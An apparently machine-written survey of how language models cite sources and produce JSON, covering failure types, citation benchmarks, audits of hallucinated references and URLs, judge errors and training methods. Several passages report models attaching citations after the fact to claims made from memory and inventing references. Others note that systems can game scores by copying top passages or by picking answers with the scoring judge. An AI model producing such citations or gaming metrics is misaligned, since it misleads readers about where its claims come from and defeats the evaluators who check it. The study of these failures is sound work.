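# Methods for controlling citation accuracy and output structure in language models

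## What makes a citation correct and a structure valid

A language model's citation is accurate when the source exists and supports the claim. The model's output has a valid structure when it follows a fixed format that a program can read, most often JSON, which stores data as named fields.

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. It works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes the loop: the model adds a token, then uses the lengthened text to predict the next one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens,

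$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. A citation number is a token in this product like any other, and so is the brace that closes a JSON object. Nothing in the formula refers to whether a source exists or a value is right.

### One answer in two forms

Suppose a user asks in what year workers finished the Eiffel Tower and how tall it is now. A search step has placed three short passages in the prompt:

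```
Passage 1: Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in March 1889, after just over two years of construction.
Passage 2: In March 2022 a new antenna raised the Eiffel Tower from 324 to 330 metres.
Passage 3: The Paris World's Fair of 1889 drew about 32 million visitors.
```

A good answer in prose:

```
Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in 1889 [1]. It is now 330 metres tall [2].
```

The same answer in JSON:

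```json
{
  "year_finished": {"value": 1889, "source": 1},
  "height_m": {"value": 330, "source": 2}
}
```

A schema describes the fields and types that the JSON must have. Here it might require that both fields be present, that both values be whole numbers, and that the source be from 1 to 3.

### How a citation fails

Small changes to this answer produce six different failures.

- The source does not exist. The answer cites passage 4, or a history of the tower that nobody wrote.
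- The link is dead. The answer cites a web page that no longer loads.
- The source is off topic. The height carries a citation to a page about Paris restaurants.
- The source does not support the claim. The height cites passage 1, which is about the tower but gives no height.
- The claim lacks a citation. The answer gives the height and stops.
- The model did not use the source. It produced 1889 from what it had learned in training and attached passage 1 afterwards.

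When a citation names a real source that doesn't support the claim, the error is hard to spot because someone has to open the source to find it. Such errors can also be far more common than invented sources. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of legal norms by 15 models and found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% named a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% named a norm that does not exist. Checking only whether the norms exist would have missed about 97% of the errors. A model classified the citations, but its flag for bad citations agreed with a three-person legal team in 91% of the cited answers they reviewed.

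In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish eight ways to misstate a real source, plus a category for the rest. For passage 2, a numeric error would be to say that the tower is 340 metres tall. An over-generalisation would be to say that new antennas raised landmarks all over Paris. A sentence with only partial evidence would give the correct height, 330 metres, but add the price of the antenna, which the passage omits. The remaining kinds are a swapped name or detail, a reversed meaning, a garbled technical term, a claim narrower than the source, and a claim for which the source has no evidence. Some cases are debatable even for researchers. Two annotators who labelled samples independently reached agreement scores of 0.76 and 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People also misstate sources in their own writing. Liu and colleagues quote a 2015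 review of medical journals that put the rate of misquoted sources at 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%.

A citation can also mislead even when the cited passage fully supports the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish support, which they call correctness, from faithfulness. They define a faithful citation as one to a retrieved document that both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model post-rationalizes when it writes 1889 from memory and then attaches a suitable-looking passage. If it picks passage 1, the printed answer is identical to a faithful one. If it picks passage 3, which happens to contain "1889", the citation also lacks support.

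Models are easily led to cite passages for claims they made from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered the supplied passages so that any answer from memory would contradict them. Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) put citations on 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as on claims they took from the passages. A reader could therefore infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking whether it had a citation. The samples were small, with 35 to 70 claims from memory per model.

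### Where the cited source comes from

A model citing from memory has no document in its prompt. It generates the authors, title and identifier token by token, so every failure on the list is possible, and the citation cannot be faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in four bibliographic indexes. Among the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

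Even when the title and identifier matched an existing paper, the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time, typically because the model got the first author right and invented the rest. The journal was correct 97.1% of the time. Refusals also complicate the ranking by fabrication rate. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and its rate among the requests it answered was 21.3%.

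Newer models can invent more references than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared models from 2025 with successors from the same families, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more often, and in every pair the newer one invented more references per response. One conjecture in the paper is that training with search tools makes models cite routinely, and that they continue to do so without the tools.

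Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts the sources in the prompt. A program cuts a document collection into short passages, a search step selects those that best match the question, and the model receives them along with the question. Wallat and colleagues, for instance, cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens, retrieved 30 by keyword, ranked those again, and kept the best five. Because the documents are stored outside the model, replacing them can change the answers without retraining. Türkoğlu recounts an early test in which a system with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia scored 70% on world leaders of 2016 and 4% on those of 2018.

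Supplying the model with numbered passages nearly eliminates citations to nonexistent sources and dead links, because a program can reject any number outside the list and there are no links to break. The passages may still be off topic, fail to support the claim, or go uncited or unused. Some systems write the answer first and then look for a matching source, and Wallat and colleagues point out that this makes the citations unfaithful by design.

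Systems that search the open web still cite dead and hallucinated URLs. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested every URL that ten systems cited. Between 5% and 18% did not load. They classed a dead URL as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, held a copy, and as hallucinated if it did not. Hallucinated URLs made up 3% to 13% of all those cited, though this is approximate because a real page that the archive never saved counts as hallucinated. The rate was 10.7% for deep research agents, which search over many steps and write a long cited report, and 4.8% for models that search once. Google's agent accounted for most of that gap, and the rate for OpenAI's agent was only 3.5%.

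A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) scored 14 models separately on whether each link loads, whether the page is on topic, and whether it backs the facts. Among the frontier models of early 2026, more than 94% of links loaded and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages backed the facts only 39% to 77% of the time. The test is strict because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and counts uncertain verdicts from the judging model as failures. But strictness cannot explain why longer searches lowered the scores for factual support. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, these scores fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed high.

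A cited paper can exist and only partly support the claim it is cited for. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on open biomedical questions, DeepSeek-V4 cited 3,342 papers that exist. A judging model rated 41.2% of these citations as fully supporting the claim, 45.8% as partly supporting it and 13.1% as not supporting it. The judging model read only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed evidence elsewhere in a paper.

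### Invented references in published papers

Many invented references get past the people who use language models. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They conservatively estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

The audit looked for titles that do not exist. A program extracted the title from each reference and searched an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of academic work. This search matched 95.1% of references. A language model then set aside items unlikely to be academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search of Google Scholar cleared some of those.

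An unmatched title is not necessarily fabricated, because formatting errors and obscure publications can also leave titles unmatched. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the overall rate of fabrication rather than labeling individual references as fabricated. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they treated that earlier rate as ordinary error and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. The total for the year assumes that the trend continued until December.

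*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows why a baseline is necessary. Its first version reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers did not lead to a source. The revised version corrects that claim and warns that extracting text from PDFs can break real identifiers, making them look invented.

The evidence for what caused the rise above the baseline is indirect. arXiv subfields with more linguistic signs of AI-assisted writing also have more excess references, with a correlation of 0.44. Checking references individually gives a much lower count. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a separate audit by Topaz's group, which verified 97.1 million references and identified 4,406 as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Topaz's figure covers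 only references that the auditors could individually identify as fabricated, while the excess would also include the effect of anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022. Neither audit measures how often real references fail to support the claims attached to them, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common than fabrication and harder to detect.

### How a structure fails

The structure of JSON output can be invalid in two ways. A program may be unable to parse the text because a brace is missing or because the model wrote an introductory sentence before the JSON. Text that parses may still violate the schema, for example by omitting `year_finished` or by giving the height as the string "330 metres" where the schema requires a number. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the schema, is meant to prevent both problems.

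An answer can match its schema and still contain wrong values. If it gives `height_m` the value 324, a schema validator accepts it because the field is present and the number is whole, even though the figure is out of date. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a record that lists someone as an "American country music artist" when the source supports only "country music artist".

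In a test of 21 models on extracting data from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text, GPT-5.4 performed best overall. Its JSON conformed to the schema 99.3% of the time, but it matched 79.8% of individual values and got every value right in 46.9% of records. Exact matching accounts for some of that shortfall, because it gives no credit for "United States" where the reference answer has "American". With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%, still well below its schema score.

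A citation inside JSON is itself a value. If the source of `height_m` changes from 2 to 1, the object remains valid, but the citation no longer supports its claim.

### What training optimises

After pre-training alone, a model continues text and may follow one question with several more, as Lambert (2025) illustrates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Further training teaches it to answer questions, and developers often use several methods in sequence. In *WildTrace*, for example, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on 2.15 million example answers, then 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, then 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

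Instruction tuning, the usual form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches by imitation. Given a prompt $q$ and an example answer $y$, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns. The sum shrinks as the model makes each token of the example more likely. If the example cites passage 1, the model learns to cite passage 1 there, whether or not the passage supports the sentence.

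Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People choose between answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates its own answers, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Accurate citations raise the score only to the extent that they influenced people's choices.

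Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses similar comparisons without a reward model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y^+) - h(y^-)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q)$$

where $h(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of this training, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the yardstick.

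Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the rewards as automated and deterministic, such as checking a mathematical result or running software tests. In the simplest case, $r(x,y)=1$ if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. A program can check that JSON parses, or that `height_m` equals 330 when the right answer is on file. Checking whether a passage implies a sentence usually requires another model because it depends on meaning.

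Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train on such rewards. It samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers the Eiffel Tower question four times, and the program rewards an answer when both values are right. If two answers pass, the average reward is 0.5, and the passing answers score +1 and the others −1. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all four pass, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, so when the program checks only the values, training also reinforces any wrong citation in a passing answer.

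## How to score citations

Scoring the citations in an answer takes five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Pair each claim with its citations.
3. Fetch each cited source.
4. Check that the source exists.
5. Judge whether the source supports the claim.

Different choices at these steps can change the score of the same answer by tens of points. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, warns that comparisons between benchmarks must also account for differences in test settings and model versions.

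A claim can be a whole sentence or a single fact. Suppose the sentence "Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in 1889, and it is now 330 metres tall" cites passage 1 from the earlier example. The sentence fails if it is scored as one claim, because passage 1 gives no height, but if it is split into two claims, the completion date passes and only the height fails. Matching claims to citations is simple when each citation directly follows its sentence. When a single citation closes a paragraph, the scorer has to decide whether it covers the last sentence or all of them, and whether to count uncited claims as failures or leave them out.

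A RAG system already stores the passages, so the third and fourth steps only require looking up the cited number. On the open web, a page may no longer exist, may block automated access, or may have changed since the model read it.

The judge in the last step may be a person, a general language model with written instructions, or an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether a passage implies a claim. None of the five steps can show whether the model being scored relied on the source when it wrote the claim, so checking that requires a separate kind of test.

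### Citation recall, precision and F1

The usual measures come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Systems answer from 100-word passages and may cite up to three passages per sentence. To measure support, ALCE uses TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, which outputs $\phi(P, s) = 1$ if the passages $P$ together imply the sentence $s$, and 0 if they do not.

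Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. For an answer with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, where $C_i$ is the set of passages that $s_i$ cites,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C_i \neq \varnothing \ \text{and}\ \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1\,\big]$$

A sentence without a citation scores 0, even if it is true.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation $c$ counts only if its sentence passes the recall test and $c$ is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant when both of these hold:

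$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\},\, s_i) = 1$$

In words, the passage cannot support the sentence alone, and the other citations support it without that passage. Gao and colleagues list recall and precision separately in their main results. Later papers, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), also combine them into their harmonic mean:

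$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here is a longer answer from the three Eiffel Tower passages:

```
Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in 1889 [1]. The tower is now 330 metres tall [2][3]. Gustave Eiffel's company built it. It has three levels for visitors. The World's Fair of 1889 lasted about six months [3].
```

| Sentence | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
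|---|---|---|---|
| Finished in 1889 | 1 | yes | 1 of 1 |
| 330 metres tall | 2, 3 | yes | 1 of 2 |
| Eiffel's company | none | no | – |
| Three levels | none | no | – |
| Six months | 3 | no | 0 of 1 |

Passage 3 gives the number of visitors to the fair, so it adds no support for the claim about the height and does not support the claim about the length of the fair. Recall is 2/5, or 40%, and precision is 2/4, or 50%. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. All five sentences are true, but F1 is low because it measures only how well the citations support them.

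A redundant citation lowers precision only if it cannot support the sentence alone. If passage 3 had also given the tower's height, citing it would have counted as correct, raising precision to 3/4 and F1 to 52%. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite several sources for an important claim.

The rule also works when a sentence needs two sources. If a sentence gives both the date and the height and cites passages 1 and 2, removing either passage leaves it unsupported, so both citations count. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case where the rule fails. If one source supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of its two facts, ALCE marks the second citation as irrelevant, even though it is reasonable. The paper also notes that several passages joined together can be too long for an entailment model to read in full, so the model misses evidence near the end.

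The definition of citation precision can affect the score more than the choice of model does. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 answers under ALCE's definitions and under revised ones. Precision was 39.5% under ALCE's definitions and 72.3% under the revised ones, while recall rose only from 23.7% to 26.1%.

In the original tests, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% on ambiguous factual questions and 51.1% on "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. Gao and colleagues also had it answer from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On the factual questions, its answers included 38.3% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% before, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7% because many of its sentences were correct but didn't resemble any retrieved passage.

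A system can get a nearly perfect citation score by copying the top search result and citing it. ALCE therefore scores fluency and correctness too. A copied passage is much longer than a normal answer, which lowers its fluency score. Copying only the first two sentences lowers the correctness score, because they leave out most of what the question requires.

### Trust-Score

Citation F1 gives no credit to a model that rightly declines to answer because the passages lack the answer. Trust-Score, from *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* by Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), combines citation quality with two other measures:

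$$\text{Trust-Score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(F1_{\text{answer correctness}} + F1_{\text{grounded refusal}} + F1_{\text{citation}}\right)$$

The citation part uses ALCE's recall and precision.

Song and colleagues measure answer correctness as the share of expected facts that the answer contains, counting only facts found in the retrieved documents. Suppose the reference answer has four facts and the documents contain two of them. ALCE gives 50% to a model that reports only those two facts and 100% to a model that adds the other two from memory. Song and colleagues divide by the two available facts, so both models score 100%. They average these scores once over the questions that the model answered and once over those that it could have answered, then combine the two averages into an F1 score.

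Grounded refusal measures whether the model declines the right questions. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for the questions the model declines and one for those it answers. Suppose the documents contain answers to 6 of 10 questions, and the model declines 5 questions, including 3 of the 4 that have no answer. Its refusals have a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 3/4, for an F1 of 67%. Of the 5 questions it answers, 4 are answerable, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 73%. The grounded refusal score is therefore 70%.

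If this model also had an answer correctness of 60% and the citation F1 of 44% from the worked case, its Trust-Score would be 58%. A model with better citations and worse refusals could have the same score, so anyone interested in citations should look at the three parts separately.

### Checking that web pages exist

ALCE and Trust-Score assume a fixed set of passages. For answers that cite the web, Rao and colleagues requested each URL and classed it as dead if it timed out, failed to connect or returned any error other than "forbidden", which many academic publishers return to automated visitors. When they opened a sample of the "forbidden" pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live.

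Exceptions for sites that limit automated requests can change the dead-link rate more than the choice of model does. Reddit is one such site, and its pages made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations. Rao and colleagues counted these pages as live after spot checks, which gave GPT-5.1 a dead-link rate of 8.5%. Counting them as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

The GPT-5.1 figure comes from a second test, larger than the ten-system one described earlier. It covered 168,021 URLs that three models cited when answering questions from 32 fields. Of these URLs, 8.2% were dead. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate varied by field, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

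Separating dead pages that once existed from URLs that probably never did helps to find the cause of the error. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had a copy in the Wayback Machine, which suggests the agent found real pages through an outdated search index. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had an archived copy, which suggests those models wrote the URLs themselves rather than taking them from search results. Each of these four models cited only about 300 to 400 URLs, so the finding about them rests on at most a few dozen dead links per model.

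Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented URLs lower bounds, partly because they excluded forbidden pages. But gaps in the archive inflate the rates, so the estimates could be too low or too high.

### Link, relevance and fact checks

A citation needs a working link to a page that supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models the same search tools and questions from two existing benchmarks, and asked each for a cited report. A rule-based parser extracted the citations and the sentences they belong to. An automatic test then checked the links, and a judging model checked relevance and facts.

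| Model | Questions with a cited report | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
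| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

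The frontier models differ far more in factual support than in working links, and newer versions did not reliably improve on factual support. Claude Opus fell by 23 percentage points from version 4.5 to 4.6 and GPT-5 fell by 11 from 5.2 to 5.4, while Claude Sonnet gained 7. The three open-source models often failed to produce a cited report at all.

The sample may be smaller than the 130 questions the paper reports. Success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% cannot come from 130 questions, but every rate in that column fits 30. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so the test gives no evidence about models released since the summer.

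The drop in factual support during longer searches, described earlier, is measured in percentage points. Between 2 and 150 tool calls, support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The "42%" average drop in the abstract is the mean of these two differences. Relative to their initial scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

GPT-5.4 declined unevenly. It had already dropped to 46% at 10 calls, stayed between 35% and 38% from 50 to 100 calls, and then fell to 17% at 150. Claude declined more steadily. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but they do not report how many citations each figure is based on, so GPT-5.4's last drop could partly be chance.

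Several features of the design affect how low the scores are:

- **Text truncation.** For the relevance check, the judging model read only the first 5,000 characters of a page, perhaps 800 words. The paper mentions no such limit for the fact check. If one applied there too, evidence further down the page would have counted as missing.
- **Citations that cover earlier sentences.** In the five-sentence answer above, the final citation would also cover the two uncited sentences before it. That makes six pairs of a sentence and a source, of which two pass, for a score of 33%.
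- **Pairs judged one at a time.** A sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against each page even if the two together support it. ALCE avoids this by joining the passages before judging recall.
- **Uncertain verdicts.** Because these count as failures, as do facts missing from the page, GPT-5.4's score of 48% does not mean that pages contradicted the other 52% of its claims.

The rule for uncited sentences is fair when the writer meant the citation to cover the whole passage, but too strict when the earlier sentences were common knowledge. The rule could also contribute to the decline seen with longer searches if agents that search longer write more uncited sentences before each citation.

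### Why deep research scores range from 41% to 94%

Other measures of deep research give much higher scores. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a measure called FACT on 100 research tasks. A judging model extracts every statement that has a cited URL and merges pairs that state the same fact from the same page. It then reads the page and decides whether it supports the statement. If task $t$ yields $N_{u,t}$ distinct pairs, of which $N_{s,t}$ pass, then over the set of tasks $T$

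$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}$$

A task with no cited statements scores 0. Otherwise, uncited statements don't affect the score, so FACT resembles precision more than recall. The five-sentence answer would give four pairs, two of which pass, so it would score 50%.

Four deep research agents had citation accuracies between 78% and 90%. Simpler models with a search tool ranged more widely, from 39% for one of Perplexity's models to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because a model can score well by citing little, Du and colleagues also count the supported citations per task. GPT-4.1 was 88% accurate but had only 4 supported citations per task, while Google's agent was 81% accurate and had 111.

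Counting uncited claims can reduce a score almost to zero. *DREAM* (2026) measures citation integrity partly by how many claims have a source. One open-source agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.8 out of 100, and another scored 1.0, mainly because they rarely attached claims to specific sources. The first agent had the highest factual accuracy score of the three open-source agents tested.

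*DRACO*, by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), scores reports against lists of criteria that experts wrote for 100 tasks. Each list has about 39 criteria, and about five of them concern citations, chiefly whether the report cites the primary documents. Suppose a task calls for a company's official filing and the report accurately cites a news article instead. That citation would pass under FACT but fail a DRACO criterion that requires the filing. Citation scores in DRACO ranged from 42% to 65%.

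Part of the gap comes from DRACO's weights. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria the report meets, divided by the sum of the positive points, with a minimum of 0. Suppose four criteria for good citations are worth 10 points each, and a fifth describes a fault and is worth −10. A report that meets three of the four and has the fault scores (30 − 10) / 40, or 50%. If all five criteria count equally, the report passes three, or 60%. Without weights, the best citation score in DRACO rises from 65% to 76%.

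The tasks are also hard by design. Zhong and colleagues started with requests to Perplexity's research agent where users seemed dissatisfied afterward. They sent a task back for revision if the agent scored above 90% on it, which happened with about 45% of the tasks. Perplexity built the benchmark and its own agent ranked first, so an independent repeat would make the ranking more convincing.

FACT can also give low scores. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two open research frameworks on the DeepResearch Bench tasks. The one running on GPT-5 scored 47% on FACT, and the one running on Step-3.5-Flash scored 41%. The four commercial agents therefore scored high partly because of the systems themselves and partly because the measure is lenient.

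The same experiment suggests that FACT misses many unsupported claims. A judging model found claims that the retrieved evidence did not support in 25 of 100 reports from the first framework and 80 of 100 from the second, although the two frameworks' FACT scores differed by only five points. One possible reason is that many of those claims had no citation, so FACT did not check them.

### Errors by the judge

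All these scores depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's entailment model agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall verdicts and 77.6% of precision verdicts. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. Precision is harder to judge partly because the entailment model outputs only yes or no and cannot recognise partial support.

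Averages can still be accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On a sample of ChatGPT's answers to the factual questions, people measured a recall of 74.7% and ALCE measured 75.3%. An entailment model with this level of agreement is useful for comparing systems but too unreliable to verify a single citation.

The effect on an average is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the true share of supported claims, $a$ the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The measured score is

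$$m = a s + (1 - b)(1 - s)$$

Du and colleagues compared FACT's judge with human verdicts on 100 pairs. It agreed with 96% of the "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts, so $a = 0.96$ and $b = 0.92$. Errors at these rates would change the scores in the table above only slightly. Claude Opus 4.5's 77% would correspond to a true rate of 78%, and GPT-5 Mini's 39% to 35%. If both $a$ and $b$ were 0.85, a true difference of 10 points between two systems would show up as 7.

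Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often the verdicts matched the reviewers' own, so readers cannot apply this correction to the paper's scores.

These errors matter more when a system selects its answers with the same judge that scores them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the factual questions, this raised ALCE's recall by 8.6 points, but human-rated recall rose by only 4.6. Part of the gain in ALCE's score came from answers that the entailment model wrongly accepted. Training with such a score as the reward carries the same risk.

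Changing the judge can also raise or lower the scores. In *DRACO*, the best system's overall score was 71% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50% with GPT-5.2 and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhong and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, and the top four places were the same with all three judges. But lower down, OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points when Gemini was the judge and lost to it by 9 when Claude Sonnet was.

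Switching the judge from Gemini to Claude Sonnet raised the scores of the two Claude models by 10 and 12 points and that of Google's agent by 2, but did not raise the score of either OpenAI agent. Claude Sonnet may score models from its own family too high, or Gemini may score them too low. These are overall scores, so the effect on citations alone could differ. A sensible precaution is to score a sample with judges from two developers and have people examine the disagreements.

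A model judge's agreement with people on other questions is weak evidence that it can check citations. The model evaluator in *CompareDR* (2026) matched 69 of 80 human preferences between whole research reports, but a reader can form such a preference without opening any of the sources.

Human verdicts are not always a reliable standard either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims from research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the test claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed at least about a quarter of the errors.

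They had to check each claim against the wider literature, which was harder than reading one cited page. Huang and colleagues chose that standard because a claim can match its source and still be wrong if the source is outdated or disputed. Checking only cited sources also misses claims that have no citation.

The specialists did much better as reviewers. When a model's verdict on a claim differed from the current one, the model had to submit its evidence, and a specialist decided which side had the stronger case. After four rounds with increasingly capable models, accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9%. The more capable models also supplied better evidence, so the change of role explains only part of the gain.

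## Instruction tuning: teaching citation from example answers

Instruction tuning teaches a model to cite by training it on answers that contain citations, and a handful of examples can improve its citations. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (Aly, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested MistralOrca, a 7-billion-parameter open model, on ASQA, the ambiguous factual questions in the ALCE benchmark. The model's citation F1 was 5.7% with instructions alone and 71.7% after training on four cited answers to questions from ELI5, ALCE's set of "how" and "why" questions.

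### Building the training data

A training example consists of a question, some retrieved passages and an answer that cites them. Good human-written answers are expensive and scarce, and ALCE provides only four. Most projects therefore generate answers with a language model and drop those whose citations fail a support check.

FRONT, the training method in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, started with 11,725 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, a web search returned 100 documents, a ranking model picked the best five, and ChatGPT wrote an answer with citations. ChatGPT then removed uninformative answers, and a classifier trained on 8,834 human judgments scored each statement in the remaining answers 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Keeping only answers that averaged at least 0.8 left 8,098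 examples. The model can still learn from bad citations under this lenient cut-off, because an answer with four fully supported statements and one unsupported one averages exactly 0.8.

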